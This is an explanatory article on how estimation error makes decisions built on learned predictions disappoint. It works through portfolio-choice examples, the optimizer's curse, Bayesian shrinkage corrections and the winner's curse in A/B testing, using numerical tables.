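# Estimation error and the gap between predicted and realised value when agents act on learned predictions

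## Acting on an estimate instead of the truth

Estimation error is the difference between a quantity and an estimate of it, and it becomes harmful when someone acts on the estimate. An investor predicts from past returns how shares will do and buys accordingly. A shop forecasts demand and orders stock to match, and an AI agent may plan inside a learned model of its surroundings. Each picks the action that looks best under its estimate and tends to get less than it expected, sometimes even less than it would have got by ignoring the data. Economists have studied the problem longest in portfolio choice, the question of how to divide wealth among assets. Harry Markowitz answered that question in 1952 for an investor who knows the average return and the risk of every asset, but real investors have to estimate those numbers from past returns.

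### Two identical assets

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of the paper published in 2009 as *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two assets each have a true average return of 8% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly return) of 20%. Their correlation is 0.99, which means they move almost identically, so the best split is 50/50. If an investor estimates the first asset's average return at 9% and gets everything else exactly right, Markowitz's formula puts 635% of the investor's wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second. The negative weight means that the investor borrows the second asset, sells it (a short sale), and puts the proceeds into the first.

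For two assets of equal volatility the formula is simple. Each weight is proportional to the asset's own average return minus the correlation times the other asset's average return (counting returns above the risk-free rate):

- first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
- second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

The two numbers, 1.08 and −0.91, sum to 0.17. Dividing each by 0.17, so that the weights add up to 100%, gives weights of 635% and −535%. With the correct 8% in both places, both numbers are 0.08 and each asset gets half.

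One percentage point causes such a large swing because the assets move together, so holding one and shorting the other carries very little risk. A dollar on each side has a volatility of only 2.8%. At so little risk, the formula assigns large positions to an apparent edge of one point, and it has no term for the chance that the edge is a mistake. DeMiguel and colleagues call the example extreme, but they report that the weights they got from actual data were much more extreme. QuantEcon's lecture *Two Modifications of Mean-Variance Portfolio Theory* likewise describes extreme long and short positions as the typical result of using historical averages in the formula.

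The investor in the example follows a *decision rule*, a procedure that turns available data into an action, here a set of portfolio weights. This rule is a *plug-in rule*, which puts estimates into the formula for the best action as if they were the true values. A *naive rule* uses no estimates. The usual one, called the 1/N rule, splits the money equally among N assets. A *signal* is any observed quantity that a rule uses to predict something that matters to the decision. Past returns are the only signal in the example, but an investor who moves in and out of the stock market might also use interest rates.

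The *estimation window* is the period of past data used to make the estimates. DeMiguel and colleagues use windows of 60 or 120 months. Each month they fit a rule to the window, record what its weights earn in the following month, then drop the oldest month from the window and add the new one. These returns are *out of sample*, meaning they were not used to make or choose the rule. A result is *in sample* when the same data is used both to fit the rule and to judge it.

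### What an action is worth

To say how much the 635% portfolio costs the investor, one needs a measure of value. The standard choice is the mean-variance objective,

U(w) = w′μ − (γ/2) w′Σw,

where w is the list of portfolio weights, μ the list of average returns above the risk-free rate, Σ the table of variances and covariances (the covariance matrix), and γ the investor's risk aversion. In words: the portfolio's mean return, minus half of risk aversion times its variance.

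The result can be read as a *certainty-equivalent return*, the riskless return that the investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. Because μ excludes the risk-free rate, the certainty equivalent is measured in excess of that rate, and a value of zero means that the investor might as well hold cash. DeMiguel and colleagues note that the expression is strictly the utility level of a mean-variance investor and only approximates the certainty equivalent of an investor with quadratic utility. Like most of the literature, they still use it as the certainty equivalent.

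For the same weights, this formula gives the *fitted value* of the action when μ and Σ are the estimates the investor used to choose those weights, and the *realised value* when they are the true μ and Σ. Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, judge portfolio rules by their realised value, averaged over all the return histories the investor might have seen. They point out that the investor could never compute this number, since it depends on the true μ and Σ, which are unknown. It also differs from the return in any particular year, which depends partly on luck. Researchers with real data can only approximate it by averaging over many out-of-sample returns.

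A risk aversion of 2 keeps the arithmetic simple, because the value is then the mean minus the variance. It also suits the example, because an investor with that risk aversion would want close to 100% of its wealth in the two assets, with little borrowing. The estimates give the 635/−535 portfolio a mean return of 14.35% and a variance of 6.72 points, so its fitted value is 7.63%. Its true mean is 8%, as for any split of these two assets, so its realised value is 1.28%, compared with 4.02% for the 50/50 split.

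Another common measure is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. William Sharpe, who devised it, describes it in his list of publications, *Online Articles and Papers*, as a measure of return per unit of risk. The extreme portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 according to the estimates and a true ratio of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the equal split.

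### Worse than predicted, or worse than no prediction

The investor's portfolio is worth 6.35 points less than the estimates implied and 2.74 points less than the equal split. The first gap is the *optimism* of the action, which is its fitted value minus its realised value. The second is the *shortfall*, which is the naive rule's realised value minus the realised value of the rule that uses estimates, when that difference is positive. Both occur in the two-asset example, but using a forecast that is too high does not necessarily do harm.

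An investor with a risk aversion of 2 divides a portfolio between two uncorrelated assets, again with volatilities of 20%. The true average returns are 7% and 1%, but the investor estimates them at 8% and 0%. The plug-in rule puts everything in the first asset. This portfolio is worth 8 − 4 = 4% on the estimates but 7 − 4 = 3% in truth, so the investor overestimates its value by one percentage point. The equal split, however, is truly worth only 4 − 2 = 2%. The investor still does better by using the estimates than by splitting equally, because the first asset really is much better than the second, as estimated.

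An investor can also predict the result correctly and still choose badly. Suppose the true averages are both 4%, but the investor estimates 4% for the first asset and 0% for the second. The plug-in rule then puts half the money in the first asset and leaves the rest in cash. The result matches the prediction but is only half as good as the equal split.

| True averages | Estimated averages | Fitted value | Realised value | Equal split | Optimism | Shortfall |
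|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 8% (correlation 0.99) | 9%, 8% | 7.63% | 1.28% | 4.02% | 6.35 | 2.74 |
| 7%, 1% (uncorrelated) | 8%, 0% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1 | none |
| 4%, 4% (uncorrelated) | 4%, 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | none | 1 |

Something like the middle row turns up in real data. One of the datasets that DeMiguel and colleagues use has only three assets: the US stock market as a whole, a portfolio that is long small companies and short large ones, and a portfolio that is long shares that are cheap relative to book value and short expensive ones. From 1963 to 2004, the plug-in rule had a certainty-equivalent return of 0.47% a month in sample and 0.45% out of sample, while equal weighting earned 0.39%, so there was a small disappointment and no shortfall. This is weak evidence, because the rule's lead over equal weighting could easily be due to chance (a P-value of 0.31). The difference between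 the rule's two returns is also only a rough stand-in for optimism as defined above, because the in-sample figure comes from a single portfolio fitted to all the data, while the out-of-sample figure comes from a rule that the researchers refitted every month.

The same problems arise outside finance. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) covers data-driven decisions in general, such as how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. It works with costs instead of returns, and uses "optimistic bias" for the average amount by which a decision's true cost exceeds its cost on the data that produced it. Decision analysts call this average lean towards optimism the optimizer's curse. The paper corrects for the bias so that a decision-maker can compare candidate rules by their likely true cost. A naive rule needs no such correction, since no data went into choosing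 it. Optimism is the relevant measure for judging how far to trust a predicted performance, but the decision to use estimates at all depends on the shortfall.

### Three ways for an estimate to be wrong

An estimate can be wrong because the data are limited and noisy, because the model has the wrong form, or because the environment changed after the data were collected. More data fixes only the error caused by noise.

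Average returns are very hard to estimate. If a share has a volatility of 20%, ten years of data give its average return with a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, nearly as large as the 8% average itself. In the two-asset example, the gap between the averages is easier to estimate because the assets move together, but its standard error over ten years is still 0.9 points. If returns are normally distributed and independent from year to year, about one ten-year history in four would show a gap of a point or more between two identical assets, so the mistake behind the investor's 635% position is a common one.

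Kan and Zhou isolate this source of error by assumption. In their setting returns follow a normal distribution that never changes, and the investor knows that they do, so nothing can go wrong except through the limited length of the data. When the investor knows the covariance matrix and estimates only the averages, the plug-in rule on average falls short of the best possible portfolio by

N / (2γT),

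where N is the number of assets and T the length of the data. The loss grows with the number of averages to estimate and shrinks with more data or more caution. For the two identical assets, with a risk aversion of 2 and ten years of data, it comes to 2/(2 × 2 × 10), or 5 points a year. Perfect knowledge is worth only 4.02%. An investor who plugs in ten-year averages, and is free to borrow and lend, can therefore expect a realised value of about −1%, and would do better to stay in cash. Mynbayeva, Lamb and Zhao, in *Why estimation alone causes Markowitz portfolio selection to fail*, reach a similar verdict. They find that Markowitz's method is likely to fail badly even when returns are normal and show no patterns over time, and they trace the failure to the fact that one usually can't tell the average returns of most assets apart with any confidence.

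*A model of the wrong form.* Suppose the investor knows that both averages are 8% but uses a model that leaves out correlation and treats the assets as independent. Diversification then seems to remove half the risk. With a risk aversion of 2 the plug-in rule puts 100% of wealth in each asset, borrowing to do so. The fitted value is 8% and the realised value 0.08%. No amount of further data on average returns would help, because the averages were right all along. (The Sharpe ratio would not reveal the mistake either. It is 0.40, the same as for the equal split, since borrowing scales up return and risk together. Kan and Zhou give this as a reason for preferring the certainty equivalent.)

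A model that assumes less about how returns behave leaves more to estimate, which adds noise. *Optimal Portfolio Choice* (2024) has evidence of this trade-off. Portfolios calibrated to an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal but also allows more frequent extreme returns, did better out of sample than portfolios calibrated to a normal one. They also generally did better than a non-parametric approach, which assumes no particular shape. The advantage over the normal distribution was largest when data were scarce, at least for portfolios that ignore expected returns.

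*A changing environment.* Suppose the investor in the earlier example knows exactly that the two uncorrelated assets average 7% and 1%. The best portfolio puts seven eighths of the money in the first asset and has a fitted value of 3.1%. If the two averages then swap, its realised value is −1.4%, while an equal split is worth 2% both before and after. The estimates and the model were both correct until the averages changed.

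Longer histories can reduce estimation noise only so far, because older data may reflect conditions that no longer hold. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who says that an investor with fifty funds would need about five hundred years of data before Markowitz's method beat an equal split, and that this holds only if the same stocks, and the stock market, are still around. A shorter data window drops outdated conditions sooner but makes estimates noisier. DeMiguel and colleagues also tried keeping every old month, so that the window grew over time, and got similar results. Their explanation is that modest changes in the window's length hardly matter when the window needed is so much longer than any they had.

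## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

Someone who compares several options and takes the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick an option whose estimate is too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that the chosen option is worth less, on average, than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero.

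*The Optimizer's Curse* cites earlier work on this idea, including a 1974 note by Keith Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects and a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding. In an auction, the bidder who overestimates the prize the most tends to win it, which economists call the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler took the term *postdecision surprise* from Harrison and March's *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). It means what a decision turns out to be worth, minus what the decision-maker expected. A negative surprise is a disappointment, so the expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its realised value.

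### The proof

Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value, meaning the value an analyst with unlimited time and money would arrive at. Let c be the option the decision-maker chooses and b the option with the highest true value, which may be the same as c.

- The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, or the decision-maker would have chosen b. So V_c ≥ V_b.
- The true value of c is at most the true value of b, because b is the best. So μ_c ≤ μ_b.

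Putting these together,

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for b. It averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is b depends only on the true values. The left-hand side is the disappointment, which therefore can't average less than zero. The same reasoning doesn't show that V_c is unbiased, because the errors help determine which option is c.

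This argument does not require normal errors, independent errors or equally precise estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average is zero only if the estimates are certain to lead to b, and is otherwise positive.

### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below the truth only if all three errors are negative, which has a one in eight chance. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and since every option is worth zero, that is also the expected disappointment. The disappointment scales with the errors, so a firm whose valuation errors have a standard deviation of $10 million should expect the best-looking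 of three equally good projects to fall $8.5 million short of its valuation.

The disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes about two for thirty options. The disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly.

Disappointment is in a sense worst when the options have equal true values. If the true values differ, the decision-maker is more likely to pick the option that is truly best, and the estimate for that option is unbiased. Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a simulation error made the figures they printed in 2006 wrong. They published a correction with new figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a consultant, Tim Nieman, alerted them. The old figures still circulate, for instance in Ben-Haim's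 notes.

| Spacing Δ | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters most in the middle of the table. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the errors, the expected disappointment is 0.54, more than twice what the original article reported. Although the estimates of the chosen options are too high on average, choosing by them still beats choosing at random. A random pick among options worth −1, 0 and 1 earns zero on average. The option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and the worst possible outcome is −1, so choosing it earns at least 0.46 on average.

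Errors are often correlated. For example, valuations of different ways to develop an oil field may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler show how correlation affects disappointment using two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the errors always coincide, the average disappointment is zero. If they are always opposite, the chosen estimate is too high every time. Shared errors give much less protection to an investor who can short one asset to buy more of another, as in the example of the 635% position.

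The bias doesn't average out over many decisions. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a planner who will face one of many possible situations and must choose between two options in each. If the planner values the plan by averaging the higher estimate from each situation, every situation adds an upward bias and the plan looks better than it is. Q-learning, an algorithm for learning the values of actions, has the same problem because it repeatedly takes the highest of several noisy estimates.

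### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker believed before the analysis. That earlier belief is called the *prior*. Suppose the true values of options of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate has a normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the expected true value of an option with estimate V is

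m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m).

The decision-maker multiplies the estimate's distance from the prior mean by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 when the estimate is precise, so the estimate changes little, and close to 0 when it is mostly noise, so the decision-maker relies mostly on the prior. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism".

The raw estimate is right on average for a given true value, whereas the corrected estimate is right on average for given data, which are what the decision-maker has when choosing. Whichever option the data lead to, its true value therefore averages exactly its corrected estimate, so the average surprise is zero and the curse is removed. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* uses the same argument to show that the choices are at least as good as before, because for any set of data, the option with the highest corrected estimate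 is by definition the one with the highest expected true value.

Correcting the estimates often does not improve the decision. If all the options have the same prior and their estimates are equally precise, the correction pulls every estimate towards the same point by the same proportion, so the highest remains the highest. Suppose there are three options, with a prior mean of 0 and with τ and σ both equal to 1. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20, and the correction halves it to 0.60. A decision-maker who believes the raw estimates picks the same option and also gets 0.60 on average, but expects 1.20. Gelman has this kind of case in mind when he says that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and not in bad decisions.

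The situation is different when estimates are not equally precise. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 2, and option B has an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5.

- A: 1/(1 + 4) × 3 = 0.6
- B: 1/(1 + 0.25) × 2 = 1.6

A decision-maker who compares the raw estimates picks A and gives up a full point of expected value. Over many pairs of options like these, with new true values and new errors each time, the higher raw estimate averages 1.00, but the option chosen is worth only 0.32 on average. Choosing by the corrected estimates yields an average of 0.40, which is also what the decision-maker expects. Ignoring the noisier estimate and taking B whenever its estimate is above zero yields 0.36, so a decision-maker who takes both raw estimates at face value would do better using only the more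 accurate one. Choosing by the raw estimates is still better than picking at random, which averages zero.

### Where the prior comes from

All this assumes that the decision-maker has the right prior. Ben-Haim, who teaches engineering at the Technion, asks where the probability distributions in Smith and Winkler's solution are supposed to come from. Some readers of Muehlhauser's essay had the same worry, and one of them posted an example that shows why it matters.

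There are ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Whoever picks the box marked 60 gets 15 coins fewer than expected, 5 fewer than the correctly labelled box holds, and slightly fewer than the average of 45.5 for a random pick.

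Whether this was a bad choice given the labels also depends on how much the boxes' contents vary. Suppose the chooser knows that such boxes hold 45 coins on average. If their contents have a standard deviation of more than about 6 coins, the shrinkage formula puts the box marked 60 ahead of the exact one, though the formula is only approximate here because dice don't produce normal errors.

One reply is that refusing to choose a prior does not avoid the problem. As the prior gets wider, the corrected estimates approach the raw ones, so taking the raw estimates at face value amounts to assuming that the true values could be almost anything. People can usually rule that out. Even a rough prior helps if it errs on the wide side. In the example with three equally precise estimates, someone who thinks that τ is 2 when it is really 1 will expect 0.96 and get 0.60, which is a smaller shortfall than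 if they had expected 1.20. The error does not change which option they choose, because any prior shared by all three options gives the same ranking.

We can also check how far the prior would have to move to change the decision. In the example above, A would overtake B if the prior standard deviation were above 2.7 instead of 1, or if the prior mean were above 1.67 instead of 0 with the standard deviation kept at 1. Someone who isn't sure of the prior may still be quite sure that it isn't that far off.

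Another reply is to estimate the prior from the options themselves. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tests a version of Smith and Winkler's method that shrinks each estimate towards the average of all the estimates. It estimates the spread of the true values by subtracting the spread that noise alone would produce from the observed spread. This can work well with many similar options. It is unreliable with two or three, as Berman and colleagues acknowledge, and if one option is far better than the rest, it will pull that option down too much. Applied to A and B, the method gives a tie at 2.5, because their estimates are only one point apart and errors as large as theirs would easily produce that gap. The case for B therefore came entirely from the outside knowledge that options of this kind are usually worth about zero.

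Ben-Haim's own alternative doesn't require a prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off, relative to its typical error, without the option falling below that minimum. If the minimum is 1, A's estimate could be one standard deviation too high and B's could be two, so the decision-maker picks B. If the minimum is 2.5, only A qualifies. The decision-maker has to say what they need instead of guessing what the world is like, which is sometimes easier. But the method doesn't forecast what the chosen option will be worth, so it can't be used to predict how disappointing the choice will be.

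The objection is strongest where there is no record of similar options. Muehlhauser's opening example includes such a case, in which a charity evaluator must judge an estimate of astronomical value for work on reducing existential risk. A prior for such projects rests largely on judgement, and the size of the correction will be as uncertain as the prior. If the errors are unbiased, though, the correction should still be downward, because the highest estimate on a list is on average too high.

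### Accepting whatever clears a threshold

*The Satisficer's Curse* (2013) extends the argument to the many decisions that don't involve ranking options. (A satisficer accepts whatever is good enough instead of looking for the best.) For example, a firm may approve every project whose estimated value is above some hurdle. The errors average zero over all projects, but a project with a large positive error is more likely to clear the hurdle, so the average error among approved projects is positive.

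Approving every option whose estimate exceeds a threshold can do more harm than choosing from a list of similar options. Suppose the projects that reach a firm lose money on average, with a mean value of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the firm's estimates have an error standard deviation of 2. If the firm approves every project with an estimate above zero, it accepts about a third of them. These have an average estimate of 1.47 but an average true value of −0.51, so the firm overestimates their value and also loses money that it would have kept by rejecting every project. With the Bayesian correction, it would approve only projects with a raw estimate above 4, about one in eighty.

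### Winners of randomised experiments

Companies that run A/B tests face the same problem in a setting where they can measure the errors. They show two or more versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors, keep the version with the best average result, and often use that result as the forecast of how the version will perform. Berman and colleagues point out that researchers who study the bias in this forecast have used competing definitions of it:

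- The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true average. This is the optimism of the choice.
- The *global* winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true average of whichever version is really best.

The difference between the two is the *regret*, the amount the company loses by not using the best version. Suppose version X truly converts 5.0% of visitors into buyers and version Y 4.8%, but in the test X scores 4.9% and Y 5.3%. The company adopts Y. The selective bias is 0.5 points, the global bias is 0.3 points and the regret is 0.2. (Unlike the shortfall, regret compares the choice with the best option, which the company can't identify for certain.)

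The two definitions can give very different values for the bias. Suppose the true difference between two versions is 0.2 standard deviations of the individual outcomes, and 50 people see each version. The selective bias then averages 0.048 standard deviations and the global bias only 0.017. If the company corrects only for the global bias, its forecast for the version it has adopted will still be too high.

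The simplest fix is to choose the winner on one half of the data and measure it on the other. Errors in the second half didn't influence the choice, so the measurement is unbiased, provided the estimates were unbiased before the selection. *Cross-fitting* repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results. But choosing on half the data leads to more wrong choices. In the example with 50 people per version, the chance of picking the worse version rises from 16% to 24%, and the average regret rises by half.

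Berman and colleagues simulated nine correction methods, mostly on tests with two versions and between 20 and 100 participants in total. No method was best throughout. Cross-fitting was best at removing the selective bias when the versions were equal or moderately different. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations or more, the uncorrected estimate was good enough and corrections mostly added noise. Some resampling methods overcorrected, turning the upward bias into a downward one. Extra noise is a particular problem for a company that wants to know whether a new version beats the existing one, because a corrected estimate may be too imprecise to tell.

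To minimise regret, the researchers recommend choosing by the uncorrected averages of the full sample. They reach the same conclusion in a simulation with up to ten versions, calibrated to data from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. The result about rankings predicts this, at least in the main simulations, where each version had the same number of participants and equally variable outcomes. The estimates were therefore equally precise, so shrinkage would hardly change their order. The recommendation may not carry over to a company that compares a long-running version with one it has barely tried.

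Iyengar and colleagues' correction is meant for decisions, such as setting portfolio weights or stock levels, where the actions form a continuous range instead of a short list. It approximates the bias with a formula, so all the data can be used for the decision and the problem doesn't have to be solved again for every split of the data. However, the formula requires knowing how costs depend on the action and how the decision rule turns data into actions. They tested the correction on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, using it to decide how cautious the portfolio rule should be. The raw average over the data made the portfolios look less costly than they were. Five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses a portfolio on four fifths of the data and tests it on the rest, made them look more costly, because each portfolio came from a smaller sample. The corrected figures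 were close enough to the true costs to identify the best degree of caution.

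## How optimisation magnifies small forecasting errors

Unlike someone who only picks options from a list, an investor who sets portfolio weights also decides how much to put into each asset. Markowitz's formula assigns more money to an asset the better its estimates look, so the more the investor overestimates an asset's average return, the more they overinvest in it. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that mean-variance optimisation in general tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs. He warned that without constraints on the weights, the results can be worse than equal weighting. He still preferred the method to many ad hoc ones, because it uses information efficiently and can take a client's constraints into account.

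Errors about risk have a similar effect. According to the book chapter *Error Maximization*, optimisation puts too much money into asset classes when the investor has overestimated their returns and underestimated their standard deviations and correlations. Adding more asset classes usually makes this worse. Yet the chapter lists the claim that optimised portfolios are hypersensitive to such errors as a fallacy. Mark Kritzman called Michaud's charge hype in a 2006 article, and Michaud replied in *Comment on: Kritzman* (2019).

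An investor who can't sell short loses little by confusing the two assets with a correlation of 0.99, because they are close substitutes. With estimated averages of 9% and 8%, this investor puts everything in the first asset and gets a realised value of 4.00%, compared with 4.02% for the equal split. This is one argument against the charge, since assets are easiest to confuse when they are close substitutes. But when short sales are possible, the same mistake leads to the 635% position and lowers the realised value by 2.74 points. Michaud's comparison with equal weighting was about unconstrained optimisation, and so are the calculations below.

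### The size of the gap

Suppose an investor knows the covariances of N assets but has to estimate their average returns from T periods of data. Returns follow the same normal distribution in every period, and the investor can borrow, lend and sell short freely. Let θ be the highest Sharpe ratio that an investor who also knew the true averages could achieve with these assets.

An investor who knows the covariances can recombine the N assets into N uncorrelated portfolios, each with a standard deviation of 1 per period. Each portfolio is then a separate bet, and the investor can still achieve the same outcomes as before. Let s be the true average excess return of one bet, which is also its Sharpe ratio because its standard deviation is 1. The squared Sharpe ratios of the N bets add up to θ².

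A position of size w in the bet is worth ws − (γ/2)w². The best position is s/γ, which is worth s²/2γ. The investor doesn't see s, however, but s + e, where the error e averages zero and has variance 1/T. The plug-in rule therefore takes a position of (s + e)/γ, with

- fitted value (s + e)²/2γ
- realised value s²/2γ − e²/2γ.

An error in either direction reduces the realised value. An overestimate makes the position too large and an underestimate makes it too small. On average e² equals 1/T, so adding up the N bets gives

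- expected fitted value (θ² + N/T)/2γ
- best attainable value θ²/2γ
- expected realised value (θ² − N/T)/2γ.

The expected optimism is the first line minus the third, or N/(γT). Half of it arises because the investor expects more than the best possible result from these assets. The other half arises because the investor gets less than that best result, and it equals the loss of N/(2γT) that Kan and Zhou derived.

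Michaud's charge corresponds to the e/γ in the investor's position. If the investor overestimates the return on a bet by e, they hold e/γ more of it as a result. The error times the extra holding is e²/γ, which is never negative. Overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out in a portfolio with fixed weights, but they can't here because each position moves with its own error.

The cost of a forecasting error depends on its size relative to the volatility of the bet, so a small error can be expensive. For a single share with a volatility of 20%, an error of one percentage point is a twentieth of the volatility. For a long-short pair of the two nearly identical assets, which has a volatility of 2.8%, the same error is more than a third. With a risk aversion of 2, the error costs about 0.06 percentage points for the single share and 3.1 for the pair.

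The expected loss N/(2γT) nevertheless doesn't depend on correlations. When two assets move together, the difference in their expected returns is easier to estimate from past returns, which exactly offsets the larger loss from a given error. The offset disappears if the forecasts don't come from past returns. For example, it would be dangerous to give an optimiser forecasts from an analyst who makes independent errors of one point about two very similar companies.

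### Twenty-five assets and ten years of data

Suppose an investor with a risk aversion of 5 chooses among N = 25 assets using T = 120 months of data, and the best attainable Sharpe ratio is 0.20 a month (about 0.7 a year). Then θ² is 0.04 and N/T is 0.208, so noise adds about five times as much to the fitted value as the assets' true prospects do.

- fitted value: (0.04 + 0.208)/10 = 2.48% a month
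- best attainable value: 0.04/10 = 0.40% a month
- realised value: (0.04 − 0.208)/10 = −1.68% a month

The optimism is 4.17 percentage points a month. The investor would do better to hold cash, as is true on average whenever θ² is below N/T. A high fitted value is also very weak evidence that the assets are worth holding, because twenty-five assets that on average earned no more than cash would still have a fitted value of 2.08% a month.

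The investor loses by taking too much risk. On average the plug-in portfolio earns 0.8% a month more than cash, the same as the ideal portfolio, because the errors are as likely to raise its true return as to lower it. But its volatility is about 10% a month instead of 4%, so its true Sharpe ratio is only about 0.08.

Suppose an equally weighted portfolio of the same assets has a Sharpe ratio of 0.12. If the investor splits wealth between this portfolio and cash in the best proportion, the result is worth 0.12²/10, or 0.14% a month. The plug-in rule's shortfall is 1.83 points. To find how much data would remove it, set the two realised values equal:

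θ² − N/T = 0.12², so T = 25/(0.04 − 0.0144) ≈ 977 months.

That is 81 years of data, during which nothing about the assets may change. Merely to match cash, the plug-in rule needs 625 months.

The formula also implies that adding an asset increases the expected realised value only if it raises θ² by more than 1/T. With 120 months of data, the asset would have to offer an independent bet with a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.09 a month, or 0.32 a year. Kan and Zhou compare a set of 10 assets whose best attainable Sharpe ratio is 0.2 with a set of 25 whose best is 0.3. The larger set is better for someone who knows the true values, but the plug-in rule does worse on it when the history is short.

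### When the investor also estimates the risks

In practice, investors have to estimate covariances too. Kan and Zhou show that the plug-in rule's expected realised value is then (kθ² − h)/2γ, where

k = T/(T−N−2) × [2 − T(T−2)/((T−N−1)(T−N−4))]

h = NT(T−2)/((T−N−1)(T−N−2)(T−N−4)).

The formula holds for T greater than N + 4. The factor k is the fraction of the best attainable value that remains if the investor knows the averages but estimates the covariances. The term h replaces N/T. In the example, k is 0.44 and h is 0.445, more than twice N/T. The realised value falls from −1.68% to −4.27% a month, while the fitted value rises from 2.48% to 3.20%.

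Estimating only the averages loses 2.08 points a month and estimating only the covariances loses 0.22, but estimating both loses 4.67, about twice the sum, because the two kinds of error multiply. In any sample, some combinations of assets look safer than they are, and the plug-in rule takes large positions in them based on equally unreliable averages. In this example, its positions are 29% too large on average.

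Many researchers had ignored errors in the covariances as minor, which is reasonable when the history is long relative to the number of assets. With 25 assets, 480 months and the same θ, errors in the averages alone reduce the value achieved by 130% of the best attainable value, and errors in the covariances alone reduce it by 7%. But with 60 months and a θ of 0.40, errors in the covariances alone reduce it by 337%, and errors in the averages alone by 260%.

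DeMiguel and colleagues used the formula to calculate how long the estimation window must be before the plug-in rule can be expected to beat equal weighting. They call this the critical length.

| Best attainable Sharpe ratio (monthly) | Sharpe ratio of equal weighting | Critical window, 25 assets | Critical window, 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | more than 200 months | about 600 months |
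| 0.20 | 0.10 | about 1,000 months | about 2,000 months |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | more than 3,000 months | more than 6,000 months |
| 0.148 | 0.145 (25 assets), 0.147 (50 assets) | 29,227 months | 158,043 months |

The third row is meant to resemble the US stock market. Six thousand months is five hundred years, the figure Gigerenzer gave for an investor with fifty funds. Estimating the covariances accounts for little of the window's length. An investor who already knew them would still need a window of 3,086 months for 25 assets.

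The critical window depends mostly on how much the best portfolio improves on equal weighting. The last row comes from a simulated market in which a single factor drives all the shares. Equal weighting is nearly optimal in that market, so an investor can gain almost nothing from estimation. The potential gain is much larger in the first row, where a few decades of data are enough for 25 assets.

The values in the table are sensitive to the assumed Sharpe ratios, which DeMiguel and colleagues based partly on in-sample results. By the argument above, in-sample Sharpe ratios are too high. For example, the best in-sample Sharpe ratio in their dataset of ten industry portfolios plus the US stock market was 0.21 over 497 months. Correcting for the expected bias lowers this to about 0.15, which makes the critical window longer if equal weighting's Sharpe ratio stays the same.

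### Why average returns are the hard part

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, pointed out that estimates of variances and covariances from past returns are much more accurate than estimates of expected returns. Even if the expected return never changed, he wrote, estimating it accurately would require a very long history of returns.

If annual returns have a volatility of 20%, the standard error of their average over n years is 20/√n percentage points. With 50 years of data, the standard error is 2.8 points. If the historical average is 8%, a 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 2.5% to 13.5%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 400 years of data.

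Observing prices more often over the same fifty years doesn't improve an estimate of the average growth rate, because that rate depends only on the first price, the last price and the time between them. More frequent observations do improve an estimate of volatility, because each one adds evidence of how much prices move. If returns are normal and volatility is constant, fifty years of monthly returns give volatility to within about 0.6 percentage points, and daily returns to within about 0.13.

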